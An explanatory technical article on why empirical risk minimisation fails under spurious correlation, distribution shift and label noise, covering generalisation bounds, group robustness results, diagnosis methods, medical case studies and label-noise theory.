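# Why empirical risk minimisation fails under spurious correlation, distribution shift and label noise, and how far the remedies work

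## What empirical risk minimisation guarantees and what it assumes

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the standard way to train a predictive model from labelled examples. It means searching a chosen family of models for the one with the lowest average error on the training examples, with every example counting equally. Least-squares regression works this way, and so does most training of neural networks to classify images or text. Statistical learning theory explains when a low average error on the training examples carries over to new ones. Its results depend on conditions that real data sets often violate. For example, annotators record wrong labels, the background of a photograph predicts the label only in the collected data, or the model is used where the inputs, the classes or the labelling rule differ from those in its training data.

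### Loss, risk and empirical risk

Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* describes learning with three components: a generator that draws inputs $x$ independently from a fixed distribution $P(x)$, a supervisor that returns a label $y$ for each input according to a fixed conditional distribution $P(y\mid x)$, and a learning machine that can implement a family of functions $\mathcal{F}$. Both distributions are unknown, and the learner has only $n$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$.

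A loss function $\ell(f(x), y)$ puts a price on a single prediction. In classification the simplest choice is the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The risk of a model is its expected loss over the whole distribution:

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big].$$

Under zero-one loss this is just the error rate on all the examples that the distribution could produce. Nobody can compute it, because nobody knows $P$. The empirical risk replaces the expectation with an average over the training set, and ERM picks the model that makes this average smallest:

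$$\hat R(f)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i),\qquad \hat f=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\hat R(f).$$

To see why the average can stand in for the risk, take a spam filter that an engineer wrote before looking at any of the $n$ emails. Each email in the sample comes from the same distribution as the emails that will arrive next week, so any of next week's could just as well have sat in the sample. The filter's expected loss on each one is therefore $R(f)$, and so is the expectation of the average. Independence does the rest, since chance errors on separate draws tend to cancel. Hoeffding's inequality puts a speed on this. For losses between 0 and 1,

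$$\Pr\big(|\hat R(f)-R(f)|\ge\varepsilon\big)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 1,000 emails, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true one by 5 percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. If the data set held a thousand copies of one email, the measured error rate would be 0% or 100%, and adding more copies would not bring it closer to the true rate.

### The guarantee and its conditions

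Hoeffding's inequality applies to a model fixed in advance, whereas ERM chooses its model after seeing the data. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares this to picking an archer for a competition based on one trial shot. If enough poor archers try out, one will probably hit the bull's eye by luck. von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give an extreme case. Inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the true label is $+1$ from 0.5 upwards and $-1$ below. A classifier that returns the stored label for each training point and predicts $+1$ everywhere else has an empirical risk of zero, so ERM can select it. It is wrong on half of all new points, however large the training set is.

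The repair is to limit the family and pay for its size. Suppose $\mathcal{F}$ contains $M$ models. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each of them and adding up the probabilities of failure gives a standard generalisation bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the family satisfies

$$R(f)\le \hat R(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With high probability, every candidate's true error is at most its training error plus a margin. This margin shrinks with the square root of the number of examples and grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, $M$. With 10,000 examples, 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence, the margin is 2.2 percentage points. A million candidates raise it to 2.9. For infinite families of candidates, theorists replace $M$ with a measure of capacity such as the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every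 possible way.

The bound uses the following conditions:

- The loss lies between 0 and 1.
- The family is limited, and the trainer fixed it before seeing the sample.
- The training examples are independent draws from one distribution.
- New examples come from that same distribution, labels included.

The theorem does not restrict what the distribution looks like. *Generalising realisability in statistical learning theory under epistemic uncertainty* (2024) makes the same point about a closely related theorem, which holds for any distribution provided that training and test share it. Seldin warns that without the last two conditions the results "are not valid", and gives the example of a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then applied to Twitter. Independence can fail too. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf point out that testing a compound in drug discovery is expensive, so chemists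 label only a few compounds, which they pick by hand rather than at random.

Large neural networks may be too flexible to meet the condition on the family. If a family can produce every possible labelling of $2n$ inputs, the margin in the bound exceeds 0.8, which is too large to be a useful limit on an error rate. Yet networks that can fit their training data perfectly often do well on new data on average. Practitioners therefore rely on a held-out test set. A model that is fixed before the test set is used counts as a single candidate, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it directly, however large the network. But the test set has to come from the deployment distribution. A test set split at random from the training collection shares its wrong labels and accidental correlations, so a high score on it is no evidence about either.

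### Shifts in inputs, classes and labelling

Write $P$ for the training distribution and $Q$ for the deployment distribution. Any joint distribution factorises in two equivalent ways:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)=P(y)\,P(x\mid y).$$

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) classifies the main types of shift by which of these factors change. Label noise and spurious correlation fit the same scheme.

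| Problem | What differs in deployment | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(x)$ | $P(y\mid x)$ | A clinic starts to see older patients; the same findings still mean the same illness |
| Label shift | $P(y)$ | $P(x\mid y)$ | An epidemic makes an illness commoner; its symptoms do not change |
| Concept shift | $P(y\mid x)$ | Possibly $P(x)$ | Doctors adopt a new definition of the illness |
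| Label noise | The true label given $x$, against the recorded one | $P(x)$ | Tired readers mark faint tumours as healthy tissue |
| Spurious correlation | How often a feature accompanies a label | The link between core features and label | One hospital, with many severe cases, stamps its scans with a logo |

Covariate shift does not change the best possible classifier under zero-one loss, because that classifier picks the label with the highest $P(y\mid x)$ at each input and depends on nothing else. The shift can still increase the error of the classifier that ERM learns. The training set may hold few examples from the region that matters in deployment, or the model family may be too simple to be accurate everywhere, so that ERM fits mainly the regions where training inputs were dense.

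Label shift changes which classifier is best. Suppose that a symptom is ten times as common among the sick as among the healthy. When 1% of patients are sick, a patient with the symptom has a 9% chance of being sick, so "healthy" is the better guess. When 20% are sick, the chance is 71%, and "sick" is the better guess. There is no general limit to the damage concept shift can do. If every label were reversed in deployment, the models that had learned the original labels most accurately would make the most errors.

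Real distribution shifts are seldom purely covariate shift or purely label shift. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) calls covariate shift possibly the most popular assumption and traces the notion to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) attributes the popularity of covariate and label shift partly to easy computation, and adds that critics have found either one alone insufficient for common tasks. It studies a broader assumption, under which the ratio $Q(x,y)/P(x,y)$ is a product of a function of the input and a function of the label, so both kinds of shift can occur at once.

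### Label noise as a shift

*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong labels create a problem of the same form as distribution shift, even though nothing in the world has changed between training and deployment. Let $y$ be the true label and $\tilde y$ the recorded one. The model trains on $P(x)P(\tilde y\mid x)$, but its users judge it on $P(x)P(y\mid x)$. Only the distribution of labels given the inputs differs.

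A noise transition matrix links the two. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the probability that an annotator records class $j$ when the truth is class $i$, possibly depending on the input:

$$E_{ij}(x)=\Pr(\tilde y=j\mid y=i,\,x),\qquad \Pr(\tilde y=j\mid x)=\sum_i E_{ij}(x)\,\Pr(y=i\mid x).$$

Label noise is symmetric if every wrong class is equally likely, whatever the input and the true class. It is label-dependent if the error rates vary only with the true class, as when annotators often mistake wolves for huskies but rarely huskies for wolves. It is instance-dependent if the error rates also vary with the input, as when annotators make mistakes mainly on blurred photographs.

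Whether label noise misleads ERM depends on the kind of noise, as a two-class example shows. Suppose an input truly belongs to class 1 with probability 0.9. Symmetric noise that flips 20% of labels lowers the recorded share of class 1 to $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$. The majority label is still correct, and with enough data ERM can learn it. Now suppose annotators mislabel 60% of one difficult type of image that always belongs to class 1. The recorded share of class 1 for those images is 0.4, so the majority label is wrong, and more data of the same kind makes ERM more likely to learn the wrong label.

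von Luxburg and Schölkopf allow label noise inside $P$ from the start, next to classes that overlap by nature, so the theory in its textbook form does cover noisy data. What it then guarantees is accuracy on future *noisy* labels. Someone who wants accuracy on the true ones needs a further argument, whose strength depends on the kind of noise.

### Core features, spurious features and groups

A core feature predicts the label in both training and deployment, while a spurious feature predicts it in the training data but not reliably in deployment. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (Liu, Chaudhary and Wang, 2023) gives the example of telling sea turtles from tortoises. Most photographs of sea turtles have a blue background, so the background predicts the label well, whereas a marine biologist would look at the feet or the shell. The ERM objective has no term that distinguishes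 core from spurious features, so minimising it favours any feature that lowers the average loss.

In the table's terms, a new mix of animals and backgrounds is a covariate shift, because the animal determines the label and $P(y\mid x)$ for the whole photograph is therefore the same everywhere. The relation between the label and the background *alone* does change, however. If the training set contains some turtles on sand, a model that uses the shell has a lower risk than one that uses the background, and ERM with unlimited data and a flexible model family would find it. If every turtle in training swims in blue water and every tortoise stands on land, the two models have the same risk, so the objective does not favour either.

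To measure how much a model relies on a spurious feature, researchers divide the data into groups of examples that share a label and a value of that feature. If group $g$ makes up a share $\alpha_g$ of the data and the model has risk $R_g$ on it, the overall risk is the weighted sum $\sum_g \alpha_g R_g$. Suppose a model is wrong on 60% of a group that makes up 5% of the data. That group adds $0.05\times0.60=0.03$, or 3 percentage points, to the average error. If the model is wrong on 2% of everything else, its average accuracy is still 95.1%. If the group made up half of the cases in deployment, the same model would be wrong 31% of the time.

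The same arithmetic applies to training. Cutting the group's error from 60% to 20% would lower average error by 2 points, so ERM will not make that improvement if it raises error on the other 95% of the data by more than about 2.1 points.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues measured such gaps on three data sets. For Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land. A standard network trained by ERM reached 97.3% average test accuracy but 60.0% on the group where it did worst (worst-group accuracy). On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, the task was to recognise blond hair, the spurious feature was gender, and the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. On MultiNLI, the task was to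 judge whether one sentence follows from another, the spurious feature was negation words, and the figures were 82.5% and 65.7%. Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy that would remain in deployment if the mix of groups changed in the least favourable way while each group stayed as it was.

### Failure of the objective and failure of the fit

von Luxburg and Schölkopf split a model's shortfall into two parts, one due to the finite sample and one due to the limits of the family, both measured on a single distribution. With separate training and deployment distributions, a similar split is more useful. Let $f_P$ be the model in the family with the lowest risk on the training distribution, and $f_Q$ the one with the lowest risk in deployment. Then

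$$R_Q(\hat f)-R_Q(f_Q)=\underbrace{R_Q(\hat f)-R_Q(f_P)}_{\text{fit}}+\underbrace{R_Q(f_P)-R_Q(f_Q)}_{\text{objective}}.$$

The objective fails when the last difference is large. In that case, even with unlimited training data, ERM selects a model that is not the best one for deployment. Label shift can cause this, as can noise that makes the majority label wrong. The fit fails when $f_P$ would have served well but training on finite data found something worse, as when a network memorises scattered wrong labels. More data of the same kind reduces a failure of the fit but does not help with a failure of the objective.

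The experiments by Sagawa and colleagues show both, with one architecture on one data set. Under standard settings the Waterbirds network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 rare ones, so its 60.0% test accuracy on the worst group came from poor generalisation, which is a failure of the fit. This is unsurprising given the bound above, because its margin is about nine times as wide for a group of 56 images as for all 4,795.

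A strong penalty on large weights then stopped the network from fitting every training image. Because ERM minimises average loss, the network now fitted the common cases and got many of the rare ones wrong. Average test accuracy was still 95.7%, but worst-group accuracy was 35.7% on the training images and 21.3% on the test images. Training to minimise the loss of the worst group instead, under the same penalty, raised worst-group test accuracy to 84.6%, which suggests that the objective had caused the failure. On CelebA, the same change of objective without the strong penalty left worst-group test accuracy unchanged at 41.1%, so a remedy can have no effect when it addresses the wrong kind of failure.

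### The data-centred view

Vapnik took the data as given and asked which functions a learner should be allowed to choose from. His remedy for a poor fit was to control the capacity of this family of functions. On handwritten and printed postal digits, with training and test sets from the same database, methods of this kind cut a neural network's error from 5.1% to 3.95% without changing its architecture.

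Liu and colleagues argue in their survey that the obstacle to trustworthy models is the structure of the available data, such as spurious features, confounding factors and dataset bias, which ordinary ERM training cannot resolve. Data-centric remedies therefore change the examples, weights or labels the model learns from, but not its architecture. The Waterbirds results suggest that this diagnosis is incomplete, because the penalty on the model's weights mattered as much there as the weighting of the groups. Liu and colleagues also insist that a claim of robustness must specify what the model is robust against. Two decision boundaries can separate the same training examples equally well, and which one relies on the core feature depends on where the model will be used.

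## Stating the deployment conditions and diagnosing the failure

A model's accuracy depends on the distribution it is tested on, so anyone who trains or evaluates a model has to decide which distributions matter. This decision comes before any diagnosis, because the same model can succeed under one choice and fail under another.

### What the model must be good at

In an invented example, two models read images from a hospital's main scanner and an old portable one. Each is equally accurate on sick and healthy patients, so only the scanner affects accuracy. Model A is right on 96% of main-scanner images and 60% of portable ones. Model B is right on 92% and 85%. If portable images make up 5% of the work, A has the better average, 94.2% against 91.7%. At 30%, B has the better average, 89.9% against 85.2%. The models tie when portable images make up about 14%.

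A hospital that knows each group's share at deployment should compare models by their average accuracy on the deployment distribution. This requires a labelled sample of deployment inputs, or at least accuracy on each group and reliable figures for the mix. Even a small sample can be useful. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) moved income classifiers from California to Puerto Rico and compared several ways of choosing each method's settings. Three rules that used only Californian data gave similar results, while choosing by accuracy on Puerto Rican data improved several methods substantially. However, this target covers only one distribution, and next year's may be different.

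A hospital that does not know the share can compare worst-group accuracy, which is 60% for A and 85% for B. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, define the corresponding loss as

$$L_{\text{wg}}(f)=\max_{g}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\mid g\big].$$

The user has to list the groups in advance and know which group each test example belongs to. Training directly for this target, as Group DRO does by minimising the loss of the worst group, normally requires group labels on the training data too. Average accuracy is also lower, by 2.5 points for a hospital that chooses B and then receives few portable images. The protection covers only new mixes of the listed groups, so accuracy on a third scanner could be lower than on either of the listed ones.

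The most cautious target is the worst-case risk over a set $\mathcal{U}$ of possible deployment distributions, $\max_{Q\in\mathcal{U}}R_Q(f)$. Worst-group risk is the special case in which $\mathcal{U}$ contains every mix of the listed groups. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains for such targets, usually with a set of distributions within some distance of the training distribution. This version needs no group labels, but the user has to choose the distance and seldom has a good reason to pick any particular value.

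CVaR-DRO, a common variant, minimises the worst-case loss over all subpopulations that make up at least a share $\alpha$ of the training distribution. If a model has an error rate of 5%, all its errors might fall in one tenth of the population, where it would be wrong half the time. For a subpopulation of 5%, the worst-case error rate is 100%. In general, the worst case under zero-one loss is $\min(1, e/\alpha)$, where $e$ is the average error rate, so this criterion can never prefer a model with a higher average error. A training loss that also depends on the model's confidence in each wrong prediction avoids this particular defect.

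The evidence on tabular data gives little reason to prefer a broad worst-case set to information about the target. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) compared 19 methods and found that the robust ones narrowed the performance gap between familiar and new data only by doing worse on the familiar data. Liu and colleagues found that DRO methods were competitive in some settings and poor in others, and that their performance varied widely between configurations. They also note that when the relation between inputs and labels differs between places, a model may have to do worse in one place to do well in another, whichever algorithm is used.

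### Accuracy by group

Diagnosis starts with the easiest test, which is to compute accuracy for each combination of label and suspect feature, such as the scanner, the hospital or the year of collection. Training accuracy in the worst group helps to separate the two kinds of failure. If it is high but test accuracy in that group is low, this suggests a problem with the fit, as in the standard Waterbirds network. If accuracy is low even in training, this suggests a problem with the objective, as in the heavily penalised network.

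Accuracy measured on a small cell is imprecise. With 56 examples, Hoeffding's inequality places the measured accuracy within 18 points of the true accuracy at 95% confidence, and narrowing the margin to 5 points takes about 740 examples. Someone who inspects fifty cells will probably also find one that looks bad by chance, so a suspicious cell is worth retesting on fresh examples.

### A relabelled random sample

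Low accuracy in a cell may also mean that the recorded labels there are wrong. To estimate the label error rate, the user draws a few hundred training examples at random and asks careful annotators to relabel them without seeing the recorded labels, since seeing them would nudge the annotators towards agreement. Algorithms that detect label errors help find mistakes to correct, but the examples they flag can't replace the random sample because they would greatly overstate the rate.

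Suppose, again with invented numbers, that annotators relabel 400 images and disagree with 32 of the recorded labels. The estimated error rate is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 5.3% to 10.7%. If 28 of the 32 disagreements concern the 100 images that truly show wolves, the rate is 28% for wolves and 1.3% for everything else, so the noise is far from symmetric. This breakdown matters more than the total because concentrated noise can make the majority label wrong. If the annotators had agreed with all 400 labels, the true error rate would very probably be below 1%.

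The new labels also contain errors, and having two annotators label each example independently helps to check them. If the annotators disagree with each other about as often as with the recorded labels, the task is ambiguous, and the estimate is a poor measure of careless labelling. Relabelling a sample of the test set in the same way shows how far the accuracy figures can be trusted.

### Removing or swapping a suspected feature

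Accuracy by group can show that a model does worse on examples where a feature's usual association with the label does not hold. This does not prove that the model uses the feature, since the rare group may be harder for other reasons. A more direct test is an intervention that changes only the feature and counts how many predictions change.

In a removal test, the user masks the hospital's logo on a scan or crops away the background of a photograph. In a swap test, the user pastes the bird onto a background typical of the other class. Both edits leave traces that may themselves affect the model, so each test needs a control. The control for removal is a mask of the same size elsewhere in the image, and the control for a swap is a different background of the same type. In a hypothetical example, if moving waterbirds from one lake to another changes 2% of predictions and moving them from a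 lake to a forest changes 31%, roughly 29 points come from the type of background. A complementary test keeps only the suspected feature. If a classifier still beats guessing after the bird is removed, it has learned to use the background.

The same idea works outside photographs. Ye and colleagues describe work that tests systems for answering questions about images by making some edits that should change the answer and others that should not. In a table, the user can shuffle one column across the rows, which keeps its range of values but breaks its link to the label. This test would have been useful for a model described in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), which predicted product quality in sheet-metal manufacturing from production speed when it should have used the forces applied. Shuffling is harder to use when columns are correlated, because changing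 one of them alone creates rows that could not exist.

The chosen target determines whether reliance on a feature is a failure and how much it matters. The same survey points out that habitat is a spurious feature if the task is to recognise a bird by its body, but a relevant one if the task is to classify birds by where they live. It also distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those that arise in sampling. Waterbirds really do spend more time on water, so a model that relies on the background may keep a good average in deployment while failing on the exceptions. A photographer's signature that appears only on waterbird pictures, however, will probably be absent in deployment.

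### Splitting a drop in performance

The tests so far need only training data and a held-out set. When a model's accuracy falls in deployment, the user also wants to know whether the inputs changed or the relation between inputs and labels did, since the repairs differ. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a method for telling these apart. It needs labelled examples from both distributions, but far fewer from deployment than training a new model would.

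The model $f$ stays fixed. Let $r_P(x)$ be its expected loss at input $x$ when labels follow the training distribution $P$, and $r_Q(x)$ the same when they follow the deployment distribution $Q$. The two can only be compared at inputs that occur in both, so the method introduces a shared distribution $S$ of inputs, whose density is high where both original densities are high:

$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

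The change in loss then splits into three parts:

$$R_Q(f)-R_P(f)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[r_P]}_{\text{harder familiar inputs}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q-r_P]}_{\text{changed labelling}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_Q[r_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[r_Q]}_{\text{unfamiliar inputs}}.$$

Here is a case with invented numbers. A clinic trains a model mostly on younger patients and uses it mostly on older ones.

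| Patients | Share in training | Share in $S$ | Share in deployment | Error, training labelling | Error, deployment labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 80% | 50% | 20% | 10% | 15% |
| Older | 20% | 50% | 80% | 30% | 35% |

The error rate is $0.8\times10+0.2\times30=14\%$ in training and $0.2\times15+0.8\times35=31\%$ in deployment, a rise of 17 points. On the shared distribution, it is 20% under the training labelling and 25% under the deployment labelling. Harder familiar inputs therefore add 6 points (14% to 20%), changed labelling adds 5 (20% to 25%), and unfamiliar inputs add 6 (25% to 31%). The two input changes account for 12 of the 17 points, so the clinic should deal with the age mix before looking for a change in the illness.

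Real inputs have too many features for a table like this. Cai and colleagues instead estimate the shares with a second classifier:

1. Compute the model's average loss on held-out training-distribution data and on deployment data.
2. Pool the inputs from both and train a classifier to tell which distribution each one came from.
3. Weight each training-distribution example by the probability, according to this classifier, that it came from deployment, and each deployment example by the probability that it came from training. If the two samples differ in size, correct the probabilities first.
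4. Compute the weighted average loss on each sample. These are the two averages over $S$.
5. Subtract neighbouring averages to get the three parts, and resample the data to get confidence intervals.

They tested the method on census data, with employment as the label and shifts that they had partly constructed and so knew in advance. A model trained on West Virginia data without education as a feature reached 70% accuracy there and 61% in Maryland. The method attributed the drop to a change in the relationship between the features and employment, because people who look alike on the other features differ in education between the two states. Adding education raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. A model trained only on people up to 25 lost accuracy on the general population because of unfamiliar inputs, and new data from all ages raised it from 66% to 73%. When young people were over-represented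 but older people were still included, the part of the loss due to familiar but harder inputs was larger, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

The split cannot compare the training and deployment labellings in regions that the training data never covered, so it counts any change there as an effect of unfamiliar inputs. It also depends on how the inputs are described. On satellite images from different years, Cai and colleagues compared plain ERM with a method that trains a network to make its internal features look alike in training and deployment. That method reduced the loss due to changed features but increased the loss due to a changed relation between features and label, and it was no more accurate than ERM on the new images.

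A drop in performance also doesn't prove that a better model exists, since deployment may be harder. Liu and colleagues check this with the relative regret, which is the trained model's deployment error divided by the lowest deployment error in the same model family, minus 1. If error rises from 20% to 30% but the best model for deployment would still have 28% error, the regret is only 7%, and changing the training data can recover at most 2 of the 10 lost points. They found small regret on five popular benchmarks when the largest demographic group was the training data and the smallest was the target.

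### Which shifts cause large drops in real data

Liu and colleagues also applied the split at scale. Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses five data sets from the US census and from traffic records, with shifts mostly between states or cities. Among 169 pairs of training and deployment data on which accuracy fell by more than 8 points, changed labelling explained over half of the drop in 87.2% of pairs, and over 60% of it in 70.2%. (The paper's introduction gives 80% for the share of pairs due mainly to changed labelling, without explaining the difference.) The paper examines seven settings in detail:

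| Prediction task | Training → deployment | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to changed labelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Change of address | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Length of taxi ride | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Severity of accident | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
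| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income (constructed shift) | Mostly younger → mostly older | 11.2 | 0% |

Missing variables are the likely reason, and the researchers found one in the Puerto Rican case. Labelling changed most among college-educated people in business, education and similar jobs, and the researchers guessed that language mattered. Adding each person's English proficiency cut the drop from 10.3 points to 2.1. It brought no significant gain in South Dakota, so the diagnosis held only for Puerto Rico.

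The TableShift results conflict less with those of WhyShift than they seem to. The 15 TableShift tasks, from health, finance, education and politics, show drops between 1.25 points, for income in a new region, and 34.5, for pupils' answers in new schools. Gardner and colleagues found that the size of the drop rose with the change in class frequencies (a correlation of about 0.7) but had no clear relation to their measures of covariate shift or concept shift. When class frequencies change, the probability of a label given the input changes too. The WhyShift split has no separate term for label shift, so it counts part of that change as changed labelling.

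Both benchmarks consist of cases selected for a drop in accuracy, so neither measures how often deployment data shift. This selection matters little for diagnosis, because a user who needs a diagnosis already has a drop in accuracy. The narrow range of WhyShift, which contains no medical data, is a bigger limitation.

Later work on tables agrees with it. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised August 2025), a successor to the WhyShift paper, covers eight data sets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Changed labelling was still the most common shift, and robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the choice of settings mattered more than the set of distributions that a DRO method guarded against. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) examined 7,650 pairs from three census data sets and also found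 changed labelling more common than changed inputs. It contrasts this with images, where changed inputs dominate. Its explanation is that people label an image from what is in it, so the same picture gets the same label everywhere, whereas a table row often omits something that affects the outcome.

### Two medical models outside their developers' data

The way images are collected can add a misleading cue. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a network on X-rays from two US hospital systems. They measured its AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems and 0.815 at a third. About 34% of the X-rays from one training system showed pneumonia, against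 1% from the other, so ranking the pooled X-rays by hospital system alone would have given an AUC of 0.861. Networks could identify the hospital system with over 99.9% accuracy. Ye and colleagues mention metal tokens in the scans as one such cue. The drop in AUC at the third system does not prove that the pneumonia model relied on the hospital system, because the third system also differed in its patients and in how it produced labels, but a removal test addresses this doubt.

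The second case is a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a maker of hospital record software, sells it, and Cai and colleagues note that hundreds of US hospitals have deployed it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The AUC was 0.63, whereas the developer had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold they examined, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays and still missed 67% of patients with sepsis. Only about one alert in eight concerned a patient who had it. These figures don't show why the model failed. Sepsis has several competing definitions, so part of the gap could be concept shift between the developer's labels and the testers', and part could come from different patients. A hospital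 that wanted to repair the model would first need to measure how much each contributed to the drop.

### From symptom to treatment

Several causes can occur together, and the matches below are starting points for a trial.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Treatment to try |
|---|---|---|
| A group does well in training but badly in testing | Failure of the fit: too few examples, which the model memorised | More examples of the group; stronger limits on memorisation |
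| A group does badly in training as well | The average loss gives the group too little weight | Rebalance the groups or train for the worst one |
| Relabelling finds errors spread evenly over classes and inputs | Roughly symmetric label noise | Limit memorisation; compare with plain ERM before paying for new labels |
| Relabelling finds errors concentrated in one class or type of input | Label-dependent or instance-dependent noise | Correct the labels there first |
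| Predictions change when a feature is swapped, but not in the control | Reliance on a spurious feature | Balance the feature across labels, or add edited examples |
| The drop comes mainly from harder familiar inputs | Covariate shift within the range of the training data | Reweight the existing examples |
| The drop comes mainly from unfamiliar inputs | Covariate shift beyond well-covered inputs | Collect and label examples of the missing kind |
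| The drop comes mainly from changed labelling | A missing variable, a new definition or label shift | Check the class frequencies; add the variable or label new deployment data |
| Accuracy drops, but a model trained on deployment data does no better | A harder task | Better input features, or a lower expectation |

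## When wrong training labels harm a model and when they do not

If wrong labels are random, they can do much less harm than you would expect from their number. In a ten-class problem with symmetric noise, even if annotators get 89% of the labels wrong, the best classifier for the recorded labels is still the best one for the true labels. At 90%, the recorded labels carry no information about the true ones.

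### Symmetric noise

Let $\rho$ be the share of wrong labels, $K$ the number of classes and $\eta_j$ the probability that class $j$ is the true one for a given input. An annotator records class $j$ either because it is true and they got it right, or because another class is true and they chose $j$ by mistake. Under symmetric noise, the probability of that particular mistake is $\rho/(K-1)$. The probability of finding class $j$ in the records is therefore

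$$\tilde\eta_j=(1-\rho)\,\eta_j+\frac{\rho}{K-1}(1-\eta_j)=\frac{\rho}{K-1}+\Big(1-\frac{K\rho}{K-1}\Big)\eta_j.$$

The first term is the same for every class, and the second multiplies the true probability by a constant. If that constant is positive, the classes keep their order, so the most probable class remains the most probable. The constant is positive as long as $\rho$ is below $(K-1)/K$, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten.

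In the earlier two-class example, class 1 was the true class with probability 0.9. If 40% of labels are wrong, class 1 gets 58% of the recorded labels, which is still a majority. If 60% are wrong, it gets 42%, and the other class has the majority. In a ten-class example, suppose a photograph certainly shows a cat. If 80% of labels are wrong, "cat" gets 20% of the recorded labels and each other class gets 8.9%. At 89% the figures are 11% and 9.9%, and at 90% every class gets 10%.

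Zhu and colleagues tested this with a small neural network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The network's test accuracy was 99.0% without label noise, 98.0% with half the labels wrong, 91.3% with 80% wrong and 9.1% with 90% wrong.

They also proved that symmetric noise is the only kind that preserves the best classifier whatever the true probabilities are, although its rate may vary from input to input. For example, suppose a blurred photograph is a cat with probability 0.55 and a dog with probability 0.45. If annotators record a fifth of cats as dogs and never make the opposite mistake, the recorded share of "cat" is 0.44, so the best guess changes from cat to dog. When each input has only one possible true class, the errors can favour particular classes without changing the best classifier, as long as the true class is still the most common recorded label for each input.

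### Relative signal strength

To cover noise of any kind, Zhu and colleagues introduced the relative signal strength. It compares what a wrong prediction costs on the recorded labels with what it costs on the true ones:

$$\mathcal{M}(x)=\min_j\frac{\max_i\tilde\eta_i(x)-\tilde\eta_j(x)}{\max_i\eta_i(x)-\eta_j(x)},$$

where 0/0 counts as infinity. In their three-class example, an input certainly belongs to class 2, but annotators record class 1 with probability 0.3, class 2 with probability 0.6 and class 3 with probability 0.1. Predicting class 1 instead of class 2 raises the error rate on the recorded labels by $0.6-0.3=0.3$, and on the true labels by 1. The ratio is 0.3. For class 3 it is 0.5, so the relative signal strength is the smaller value, 0.3. If annotators had recorded class 3 most often, predicting class 3 would have cost nothing on the recorded labels, and the strength would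 have been zero.

Under symmetric noise, the strength is the constant $1-K\rho/(K-1)$ from the formula above. It is 0.2 for two classes with 40% wrong labels and 0.11 for ten classes with 80% wrong labels.

### Limits for every method

Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of inputs whose relative signal strength is at most some value $\kappa$, and let $R(f^*)$ be the lowest possible error rate on true labels. Zhu and colleagues proved that for any training method that uses $n$ noisy examples, there is a problem of this kind on which its expected excess error satisfies

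$$\mathbb{E}[R(\hat f)]-R(f^*)\ \ge\ \frac{K-1}{K}\,\varepsilon+\Omega\Big(\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac1n}\Big).$$

ERM that ignores the noise comes close to this limit. On every such problem it satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[R(\hat f)]-R(f^*)\ \le\ \varepsilon+\tilde{O}\Big(\frac{1}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}\Big),$$

where $V$ is a multi-class version of the VC dimension, $\Omega$ hides a constant, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. This bound assumes that ERM minimises the zero-one loss and that the model family contains the best classifier for the noisy labels.

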